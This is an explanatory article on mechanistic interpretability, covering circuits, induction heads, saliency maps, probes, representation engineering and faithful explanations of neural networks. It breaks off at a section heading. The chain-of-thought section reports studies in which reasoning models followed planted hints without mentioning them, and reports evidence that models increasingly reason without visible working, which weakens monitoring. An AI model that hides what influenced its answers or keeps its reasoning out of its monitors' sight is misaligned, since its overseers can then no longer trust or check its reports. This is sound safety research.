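# Mechanistic interpretability: what counts as a faithful and detailed account of a trained neural network

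## What mechanistic interpretability is and where it came from

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by describing the internal steps that produce its outputs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The name dates from 2020, when it referred to work on image classifiers. From 2021, much of the work moved to language models.

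The people who build a neural network can read every number in it and record every intermediate result, but they still cannot explain how it does what it does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software. A delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. Amodei borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, who says these systems are "grown more than they are built". Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, but nobody designs the mechanisms that emerge from training.

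### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list. The numbers in these lists are activations, and they differ from one input to the next. The weights stay the same once training has ended, and they set how much each number in one layer counts towards each number in the next. A neuron is a single unit in a layer. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that will come up again, a neuron adds up the activations before it, each multiplied by a weight, and replaces a negative total with zero:

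activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

This sum is easy to compute, but a reader can't interpret w₁ without knowing what both a₁ and the total stand for.

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its results to it, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. A typical layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each position separately. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 such layers.

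The output of an attention head at position i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The shares add up to one. They come from a comparison between a "query", which the head computes at position i with the weights W_Q, and a "key", which it computes at position j with the weights W_K. The better the match, the larger the share. Elhage and colleagues draw attention to a convenient fact about this arrangement: W_Q and W_K settle where the information comes from, W_V and W_O settle what information moves, and one can study the two separately. After the last layer the model turns the final position's numbers into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next.

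Researchers often use three further terms. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents internally. InceptionV1, for example, has features for wheels and car windows. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and the connections between them that carries out one behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a circuit that detects cars, in which the weights into one neuron make it respond when there are windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. An intervention is a change that researchers make to an activation while the network runs, to see what depends on that activation. Anthropic once increased the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

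### The analogy with reverse engineering

Elhage and colleagues based their definition of mechanistic interpretability on reverse engineering, in which a programmer works back from a complicated compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer runs, to readable source code. They wanted to do the same for transformers.

Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), spelled out the comparison. The weights correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature to a variable. Olah took the comparison seriously because the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with its dimensions, so nobody can find out what a network does by trying inputs one after another. Programmers avoid this problem because code is a finite description that covers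 every input, and a network's weights are also such a description. Olah did not expect the result to be short, and expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

To understand a program's instructions, a reverse engineer first has to divide its memory into variables and work out what each one holds. Olah considers the equivalent step for networks, dividing activations into features, arguably the central task, but admits that "feature" is hard to define. Defining a feature as any property a person could put into words excludes features that people do not understand, while defining it as any function of the input makes "car or cat" as much a feature as "car". Olah leans towards defining features as the independent units into which activations decompose, or as whatever a network would give its own neuron if it had enough neurons, but neither definition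 gives researchers a way to recognise a feature.

The analogy also fails in that a compiled program was produced from source code, while a trained network has no source code to recover. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that training goes straight from an objective to a set of parameters. If two researchers produce different readable programs from the same network, they therefore can't settle which is right by checking them against an original.

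### The Circuits thread

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's answer and dominated interpretability research on images at the time. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term's first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. The adjective was already in use by June 2018, when Daniel Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), published a post on "mechanistic transparency" (CHAI, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, 2018).

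The thread appeared in the online journal Distill. Its editors suggested in their introduction that, although InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, a group could conceivably go through them one by one and try to understand each neuron and its connections. *Zoom In* opened the series with three claims. Olah and colleagues called them speculative and modelled them on the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

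Olah and colleagues' first claim was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer (often just one neuron). Their best example is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. They gave seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors. When they generated images to excite such a neuron as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, its activation gradually fell and that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. They also set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of the real ones, and it behaved much like the originals. They acknowledged that this evidence does not exclude a rare second kind of image that also activates the neurons,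 and that many of the smaller weights remained unexplained. Another neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They attributed this to superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons.

They claimed that weights connect features into circuits, and that a person can read the algorithms these circuits implement. For example, a 5×5 grid of weights links an early, cruder curve detector to a later one of the same orientation, and the positive weights lie along the shape of a curve. The later neuron therefore responds when the early ones detect short pieces of curve in the right places, and pieces at opposing orientations inhibit it. A larger circuit, four layers deep, detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other and then join in neurons that respond to heads facing either direction.

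The last claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues had little evidence for this, and called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and one other simple family of neurons in several image models, including AlexNet and VGG19. Without universality, every new model has to be studied from scratch, though the other two claims could still be true.

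The standard of proof that Olah and colleagues proposed has held up better than some of the details. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change, so a claim about a circuit can be proved wrong. But such a claim covers only a tiny part of the network. They thought that, with enough effort, one could break statements about a whole model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, though in 2020 this was still a hope.

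### From images to language: induction heads

Several people from the Circuits thread moved to Anthropic and turned to transformers. Elhage and colleagues started with very small ones, which had at most two layers and no MLP blocks. They had had much less success with MLPs than with attention, and they described leaving MLPs out as a major weakness of their work.

With no layers, such a model can only predict the next token from the current one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". One layer of attention adds rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C becomes more likely". These rules amount to a very large look-up table. With two layers, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models mostly use this to form what they named induction heads.

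The model receives the sequence ABABA at positions 1 to 5, where A and B stand for any two tokens, and has to predict the token at position 6.

1. In the first layer, a head attends from each position to the one before it and writes down which token it found there. Positions 2 and 4, which hold B, now also carry the information "preceded by A". Positions 3 and 5, which hold A, carry "preceded by B".
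2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query at position 5 from the token there, A. It computes its keys from what the first head wrote, so the query matches positions that carry "preceded by A". Those are positions 2 and 4, and they get most of the attention.
3. The induction head copies the token at those positions into its output, which raises the score of B.

The first head shifts the keys along by one token, so when the second head matches on A, it attends to whatever came after A. Without this shift, it would attend to the earlier As and could only copy A again.

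The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it can be tested on random text. Elhage and colleagues fed the model a string of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which word usually follows which are useless. The heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights directly and found that the relevant matrices favour matching and copying identical tokens, as they should if the account is correct.

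In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then went much further and hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning is a model's ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones, and they measured it as the loss (the prediction error) at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. Induction heads would produce it by following a looser version of the rule, which matches tokens that are similar but not necessarily identical.

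Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and removed attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning, which is causal evidence. For large models, the evidence was mainly about timing. Induction heads form early in training, just when in-context learning suddenly improves, and changes to the architecture that shift one also shift the other. This suggests a link, but something else might form at the same moment, and Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence for large models as medium and correlational. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) has since examined the timing more closely and reports that the heads take longer to emerge when the context is longer.

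Olsson and colleagues found the weights of large models too hard to analyse, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one and raises that token's score. A head in a large model can pass this test without anyone having shown that it works by the steps above, so when a report describes an induction head, it is worth checking whether the paper tested the behaviour or the mechanism.

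### Four uses of one word

By 2024 the label "mechanistic" was used so widely that researchers were publicly asking what it meant. Jacob Andreas suspected it was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted its uses into four categories.

In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside the network that explain all or part of how it turns input into output. Tests that only compare inputs with outputs do not count, and neither do studies that only find a correlation between activations and some property of the text. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals counts, causal or not. In the narrow cultural sense, mechanistic work is whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces. In the broad cultural sense, the word covers all interpretability research, especially on language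 models.

The cultural senses exist because two groups came to the same subject separately, one from work on language models and the other from work on image models. Researchers in natural language processing had been publishing on the internals of language models since at least 2016. They had a workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020. They already studied single neurons and attention patterns, and they trained probes, small classifiers that read a property off the activations. When Olah introduced the new term, he was contrasting his work with saliency maps for images, and in that setting the contrast was real. The Circuits researchers then moved to language, where much of what they proposed continued existing work.

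Many newcomers came from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they believed that AI might threaten human survival and that understanding the models could help reduce that risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, in forums such as LessWrong and at invitation-only workshops, and many language researchers did not know the work existed. When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, the older group complained that they were rediscovering existing methods and failing to cite earlier work.

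Saphra and Wiegreffe give an example of how little the technical distinction meant by then. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both induction-head papers, wrote a popular guide in 2022 that distinguished the field by its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one the network computed on a different input, as mechanistic, but classed the paper he credited for the technique as non-mechanistic. Many language researchers eventually adopted the label themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that grants and students were part of the reason.

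Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give much the same history, but they rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe for it, so their account adds little independent support. Their literature counts do show that the label is a poor search term. When they searched one large database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", they found 23 publications for 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". Part of the gap comes from work published only on blogs, and part from papers that do the same thing under another name.

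Some researchers ask for more than the narrow technical sense does. They call an explanation mechanistic only if it gives a complete causal path from the model's input, through its internal representations, to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that this definition excludes most of the field's early work, including induction heads. To explain ABABA by that standard, researchers would also have to show how the model recognises the input as a repeating pattern of two tokens, and how it gets from attending to the right place to predicting B.

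The objection is fair for large models, but it seems too harsh for the two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, who followed the computation through the weights from the input tokens to the output scores, though only after leaving out the MLPs. A complete path also makes more sense as a goal than as a requirement for counting as mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the field as aiming to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. Some leading teams have since moved away from that aim.

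From here on, "mechanistic" has the narrow technical sense. A mechanistic account identifies internal parts of the network, describes what each does and how they work together to turn input into output, and presents these parts as causes of the behaviour. It may cover only part of the path from input to output. How much it covers is its completeness, which comes in degrees and must be judged separately. The two-head account of ABABA is mechanistic by this definition, regardless of its author's field or when it was published.

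## Telling a mechanistic explanation from other kinds

A heat map over an image, a classifier trained on activations and a diagram of attention heads can all be presented as explanations of the same network, but they support different conclusions. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

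### The four conditions

A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself, up to its scores for the next token. It does not cover the software that a chatbot adds around the network, which picks a token, feeds it back in, and may call a search engine or a second model. The two-head account of ABABA is model-level because it explains why the network's scores favour B. Blaming a chatbot's wrong answer on an outdated page returned by its search tool may well be right, but that explanation is about the system around the network, so it is not model-level.

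An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's everyday example of a failure is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. Its steps follow one another, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. In the ABABA example, the head that writes down the previous token meets the requirement because we can inspect its weights and activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's machine learning example of a failure is a 2023 study by Varma and colleagues, which asked why some networks memorise their training data long before they learn the general rule. The study's answer relied on how "efficient" the competing circuits are, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard efficiency as a hypothesised measure, not a part of the network. This is debatable, because efficiency could be a property of circuits that do exist.

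A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect. "The rod expands because all metals expand when heated" doesn't qualify, because it cites a law and describes no process. "Its atoms vibrate more, which pushes them further apart" does. The account of ABABA also qualifies, because the first head writes a label, the second head matches on it, and the copied token raises a score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude correlations and purposes as well as laws, so "this head is there to copy text" doesn't qualify either, because it states a purpose.

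A falsifiable explanation rules out some possible results, a condition that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss only briefly. For example, if the account of ABABA is right, removing the first head should leave the second one without a target, and the model's preference for B should fall. The claim "The network understands repetition in a distributed way" fails this condition until someone names a result that would count against it.

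### Where the test is open to dispute

The model-level condition is mostly a convention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it historically contingent and accept that one could study whole systems causally and mechanistically. The convention is limiting for an AI agent that works for hours, because much of what the agent does depends on rereading its own notes and calling other programs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that model-level explanations may not be enough for such systems, and compare groups of interacting agents to a flock of birds, which is hard to understand by studying one bird at a time.

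The ontic condition is harder to apply, because nobody has a direct test for whether a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely instead on an argument from the philosophy of science. Satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, and its success would be a miracle if the theory were far from true. Likewise, they argue, an explanation that predicts a network's activations layer by layer and holds up under interventions is probably close to what the network does. They admit that the statistical tests researchers run may be much too weak to support this conclusion. The argument also doesn't settle which of two incompatible accounts is right when both predict equally well.

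Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a causal chain "without any unexplained gaps", which is similar to the complete path that Saphra and Wiegreffe thought too strict a requirement. The requirement is not too strict if it applies only to the part of the computation that an account is meant to cover.

The test also classifies explanations without measuring how good they are. A printout of every multiplication the network performs on one input seems to meet all four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof of the output, but it teaches a reader almost nothing. A short, readable account can also meet the conditions and still describe the wrong steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the match between an account's steps and the network's own as a separate property, explanatory faithfulness. They do not consider mechanistic explanations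 inherently superior, since they expect several non-mechanistic methods to be useful.

Here is how the main alternatives fare:

| Approach | Question it answers | Model-level | Ontic | Causal-mechanistic | Falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps and other input attribution | Which parts of this input mattered? | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Probes | Can one read this property off the activations? | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
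| Concept-based methods | Does this human concept affect the output? | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Models built to be interpretable | Which rule produced this decision? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if small | Yes |
| Behavioural tests | What does the system do on these inputs? | Usually not | No | No | Yes |
| Written chain of thought | What working did the model write down? | No | Partly | No | Partly |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that concept-based methods are not causal-mechanistic and that chains of thought are not model-level. The other entries are based on their definitions, and some are arguable. Most of the distinctions between approaches come from the causal-mechanistic condition and few from falsifiability, since almost every approach can produce a claim that might turn out false.

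### Saliency maps and other input attribution

The simplest saliency maps highlight pixels according to the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly. Other methods refine this. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral "baseline" input, such as a black image, to the real one. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the inputs. Guided Backpropagation computes a modified gradient, discarding negative values as it works back through the network.

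These methods suit someone who wants to know, for instance, whether a classifier diagnosed a disease from a watermark on the X-ray. They connect inputs to an output and leave out everything in between, so they are not causal-mechanistic. Researchers relied on subjective judgment to decide whether the methods identified the right inputs until *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests.

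In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing it had learned was left. A saliency map that explains the trained network should change as this happens. Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the map's values became unrelated to the originals almost at once, but the map still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, and a person could easily have mistaken it for a real explanation.

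For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a handwritten 0 looks like, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. They also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of these tests depend on the data. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the weight test. The 2018 results are therefore good evidence that a convincing picture proves little, but weaker evidence for a fixed ranking of methods.

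Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, then proved something more general about Integrated Gradients, SHAP and any other method with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions for an input add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Both sound like virtues. But suppose that a lender's model scores people on a single number x, that the baseline is x = 0, and that an applicant has x = 1. Consider two possible models:

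- Model A: f(x) = x
- Model B: f(x) = 4x up to x = ½, and 3 − 2x beyond it

Both models score the baseline 0 and the applicant 1, so completeness forces the same attribution, 1, in both. But if the applicant raises x slightly, the score goes up under Model A and down under Model B. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, since any of the functions that a model adds up could behave like Model B.

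Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, for reasonably complex neural networks, people cannot rely on such attributions to tell, any better than by random guessing, whether increasing an input raises the output or whether the output is sensitive to that input at all. Researchers do draw such conclusions. In one study of clinical trials, they took near-zero attributions to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

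The theorem concerns the worst case, because it requires a method of inference to work for every model in a broad class. It does not apply to linear models, and inference may be more reliable for a particular network. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found average-case failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. Attribution is still useful as a starting point, and Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, accepts that saliency methods may not give a complete mechanistic explanation but values them for suggesting which parts of a network to examine.

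### Probes

A probe is a classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, off a network's activations. High accuracy suggests that the network represents the property, but the probe may have learned the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", where a probe can memorise that the word's activations go with the label "verb" and score well without learning anything about grammar.

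Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, relabelled the whole text accordingly, and trained the same kind of probe on it. "Walk" might now be an adjective wherever it occurs. Nothing in the network corresponds to these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. The measure they proposed is the gap between the two results:

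selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Suppose a probe gets 97% of the real labels right. If it also gets 92% of the random ones right, its selectivity is only 5 points, and most of its success could be memorisation. If it gets 60% of the random ones right, the activations probably make the real property easy to read. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on parts of speech, simple linear probes were about as accurate as probes with a hidden layer, and more selective. On a harder task, predicting which words depend grammatically on which, the larger probes were more accurate. Hewitt and Liang could make the larger probes more selective while losing only a little accuracy, but dropout, the usual way to restrain them, often didn't achieve this.

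*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need a baseline but criticises the random-label control. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, yet in the control it always gets the same label. The control is therefore easier than real language in one respect, and the best way to solve it is pure memorisation. Selectivity is best read as a warning sign. When it is low, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it, nobody can tell whether the probe has found the property or something incidental.

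Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers patch it into another run. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers built controls by shuffling the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers they focused on beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

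Even a highly selective probe shows only that a network carries certain information, which the network may never use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The first is that the activations carry information about the property, which is all a probe tests. The second is that the model uses that information, so its performance drops when researchers remove it. The third is that the model can be made to misrepresent an input, because patching in information can lead it to treat the input as having a property it lacks.

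### Concept-based methods and top-down work on representations

Some researchers start with a human concept and look for it in the network. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested whether stripes affect how an image classifier recognizes zebras. They trained a linear classifier to separate pictures of stripes from random pictures by their activations in one layer of the network, which gave them a direction for "striped". They then counted how many zebra pictures would get a higher zebra score if their activations moved slightly in that direction, and compared this with the counts for directions derived from random sets of pictures.

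Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied a related idea to language models in *Representation Engineering*. They prompted a model to be honest or dishonest and took a direction from the difference in its activations. They could use this direction to monitor the model, or add it to the activations to change what the model wrote. They called the approach top-down because it starts with a high-level concept instead of neurons and circuits.

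This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, since changing the activations can show that a direction affects the output. It also shows whether anyone can detect or adjust the trait, which many users care about more than circuits. But a direction labelled "honesty" may partly represent something that accompanied honesty in the prompts, such as a formal tone. Pushing activations along a direction shows how the network responds to that change, which may differ from how it uses the direction on ordinary text. A successful push establishes one causal link, from the direction to the output. These methods fall short of a mechanistic account because they don't identify the steps that produce the direction or those that turn it into words.

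### Models built to be interpretable

Cynthia Rudin thinks that trying to explain opaque models is a mistake when they are used for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the person relying on it doesn't know which.

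Rudin also disputes the need for opaque models, because she finds that simple ones are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or income. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and the number of earlier offences, predicts arrests about as well. A defendant can read the rules, check that the court has the right number of offences, and dispute the result, so the rules are more useful to the defendant than even a completely correct circuit diagram would be.

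Her argument is convincing for decisions like these. It is weaker against mechanistic accounts in general, because an account can openly leave out detail and still be accurate about the rest. A larger problem for her argument is that nobody has a list of rules that can write an essay or a computer program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that readability depends on size, and that a linear model with a great many correlated inputs can also be hard to interpret. They also mention a possible "interpretability tax", a loss of performance from using a model that people can follow. Some researchers are now looking for a middle way by training networks with very few connections.

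### Behavioural testing

The most direct way to learn what a system does is to try it. Developers give it thousands of tasks and record the results, usually with the same tools and software that customers will use. These tests measure the behavior people rely on, but not the internal steps that produce it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that there are too many possible inputs for a summary of test results to cover. The summary either omits most of them or averages over cases that may differ, so it is a poor guide to unfamiliar situations. They compare a model known only by its test record to an oracle that recommends a share. An investor would want to know about the company's business, not just that the oracle's earlier tips worked out. The record is even less reliable if the model might be deceptive.

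Some questions are better answered by testing the model than by any method described so far. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what they could change to get a different decision, a problem researchers call algorithmic recourse. An account of the network's internal parts would not tell them directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. They find that, once the question is precise, this brute-force approach can outperform complicated attribution methods. The lender can raise the credit score in the application, resubmit it and see whether the decision changes. This tests only the changes the lender tries, but an applicant can realistically make only a few.

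### A model's written chain of thought

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the only approach here in which the explanation comes from the model itself, and it is very convenient. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Saxe, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring these texts for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and final outputs.

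The text also does some causal work, because the model reads what it has already written. It doesn't follow that the text mentions everything that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the design on a larger scale, and his procedure shows how it works:

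1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If the answer switches to the hinted option, the case counts as one in which the hint influenced the model.
4. A second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues found that when hints influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A model they trained with rewards for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

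Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. On average, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged hints that came from unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but hints that said they had chosen the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. Someone who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to it, compared with 28.6% of the answers.

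The exact percentages are unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the difference comes from his blunter hints, a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. When he replaced the judge with a mixture of keyword rules and other models, the average rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. Even so, every model sometimes followed a hint without mentioning it. There is no sign that scores are steadily declining, since the newer DeepSeek model did better than R1. But acknowledging a hint is a low bar, because a chain of thought could mention the professor and still leave out most of the computation.

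By other measures, written reasoning is becoming less informative. In March 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text better also reason better without written steps, and that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase a model's control over what it writes. They acknowledge that these abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve.

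The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to institute figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes.

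If a model can solve only six-minute problems without written working, and its chain of thought shows no 40-minute calculation, it probably didn't do one. That inference no longer holds for GPT-6 Astra, so finding out whether it did the calculation would require evidence from its activations.

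## Stating exactly what an account claims

Researchers call an account faithful when it matches the network it describes. The word means little until they specify which behaviour the account explains, on which inputs, at what level of description and how precisely. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", so readers have to look for these four details in each paper.

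### Behaviour, inputs, level and precision

The two-head account of ABABA explains why the model gives a higher score to a token that followed the current one earlier in the text, but not other behaviours, such as how the model closes a bracket. The account's scope also depends on the input distribution. Elhage and colleagues tested the heads on repeated random tokens. On ordinary prose, other parts of a model might make the same prediction from the statistics of English, so the result on random tokens doesn't show how much the heads contribute to predictions on prose.

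For the level of description, many researchers use a scheme that David Marr, who studied vision, published in 1982. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply its three levels to neural networks:

- The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is appropriate. In the ABABA example, the model predicts that a pattern will continue.
- The algorithmic level covers the representations and the steps. One head labels each position with the token before it, and another matches on the label and copies.
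- The implementation level covers how the hardware carries out the steps. For a network, this means matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them.

Engineers already know almost everything about the implementation level. Mechanistic accounts mostly describe the algorithmic level, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi want them detailed enough to run as a program. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) compare the task with cognitive science, which looks for explanations between the brain's biochemistry and a person's observable behaviour.

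Accounts at the algorithmic level can still differ in detail, and an account can be too detailed as well as too vague. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson card, "it pecked because the card was crimson" is misleading, because it suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one.

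Dmitry Vaintrob wrote in 2025 that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Ayonrinde and Jaburi, prompted by Nora Belrose, add that one also has to name the metric, because different metrics can give very different impressions of the same model. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a machine adds whole numbers, and a simpler model describes it by rounding each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 12 + 25 the model gives 30, which matches the true sum, 37, rounded down. For 17 + 25 it also gives 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40, so the model is off by ten. It makes this error for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so it is right 55% of the time, its average error is 4.5, and its largest error is 10.

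### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Two people can multiply 25 by 16 and both get 400, one by doubling 25 four times and the other by adding 20 × 16 and 5 × 16. You could tell who used which method from their scrap paper, but not from their answers.

An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. Scores that compare a circuit's outputs with those of the whole network measure this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as a stronger property, which also depends on the intermediate steps. An account E is explanatorily faithful to a model M on a distribution D to the extent that

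sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i, for inputs from D

where xᵢ stands for M's activations at layer i and sᵢ for the activations that E predicts there.

Few accounts are detailed enough for this definition to apply directly. The account "it adds the first two numbers first" predicts an intermediate value such as 9, but even a small language model has hundreds of activations at each position, so someone has to specify which of them represent the 9. Even if those activations match the predicted value, the network might not use it to compute the answer, which is also a limitation of probes.

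### Causal abstraction

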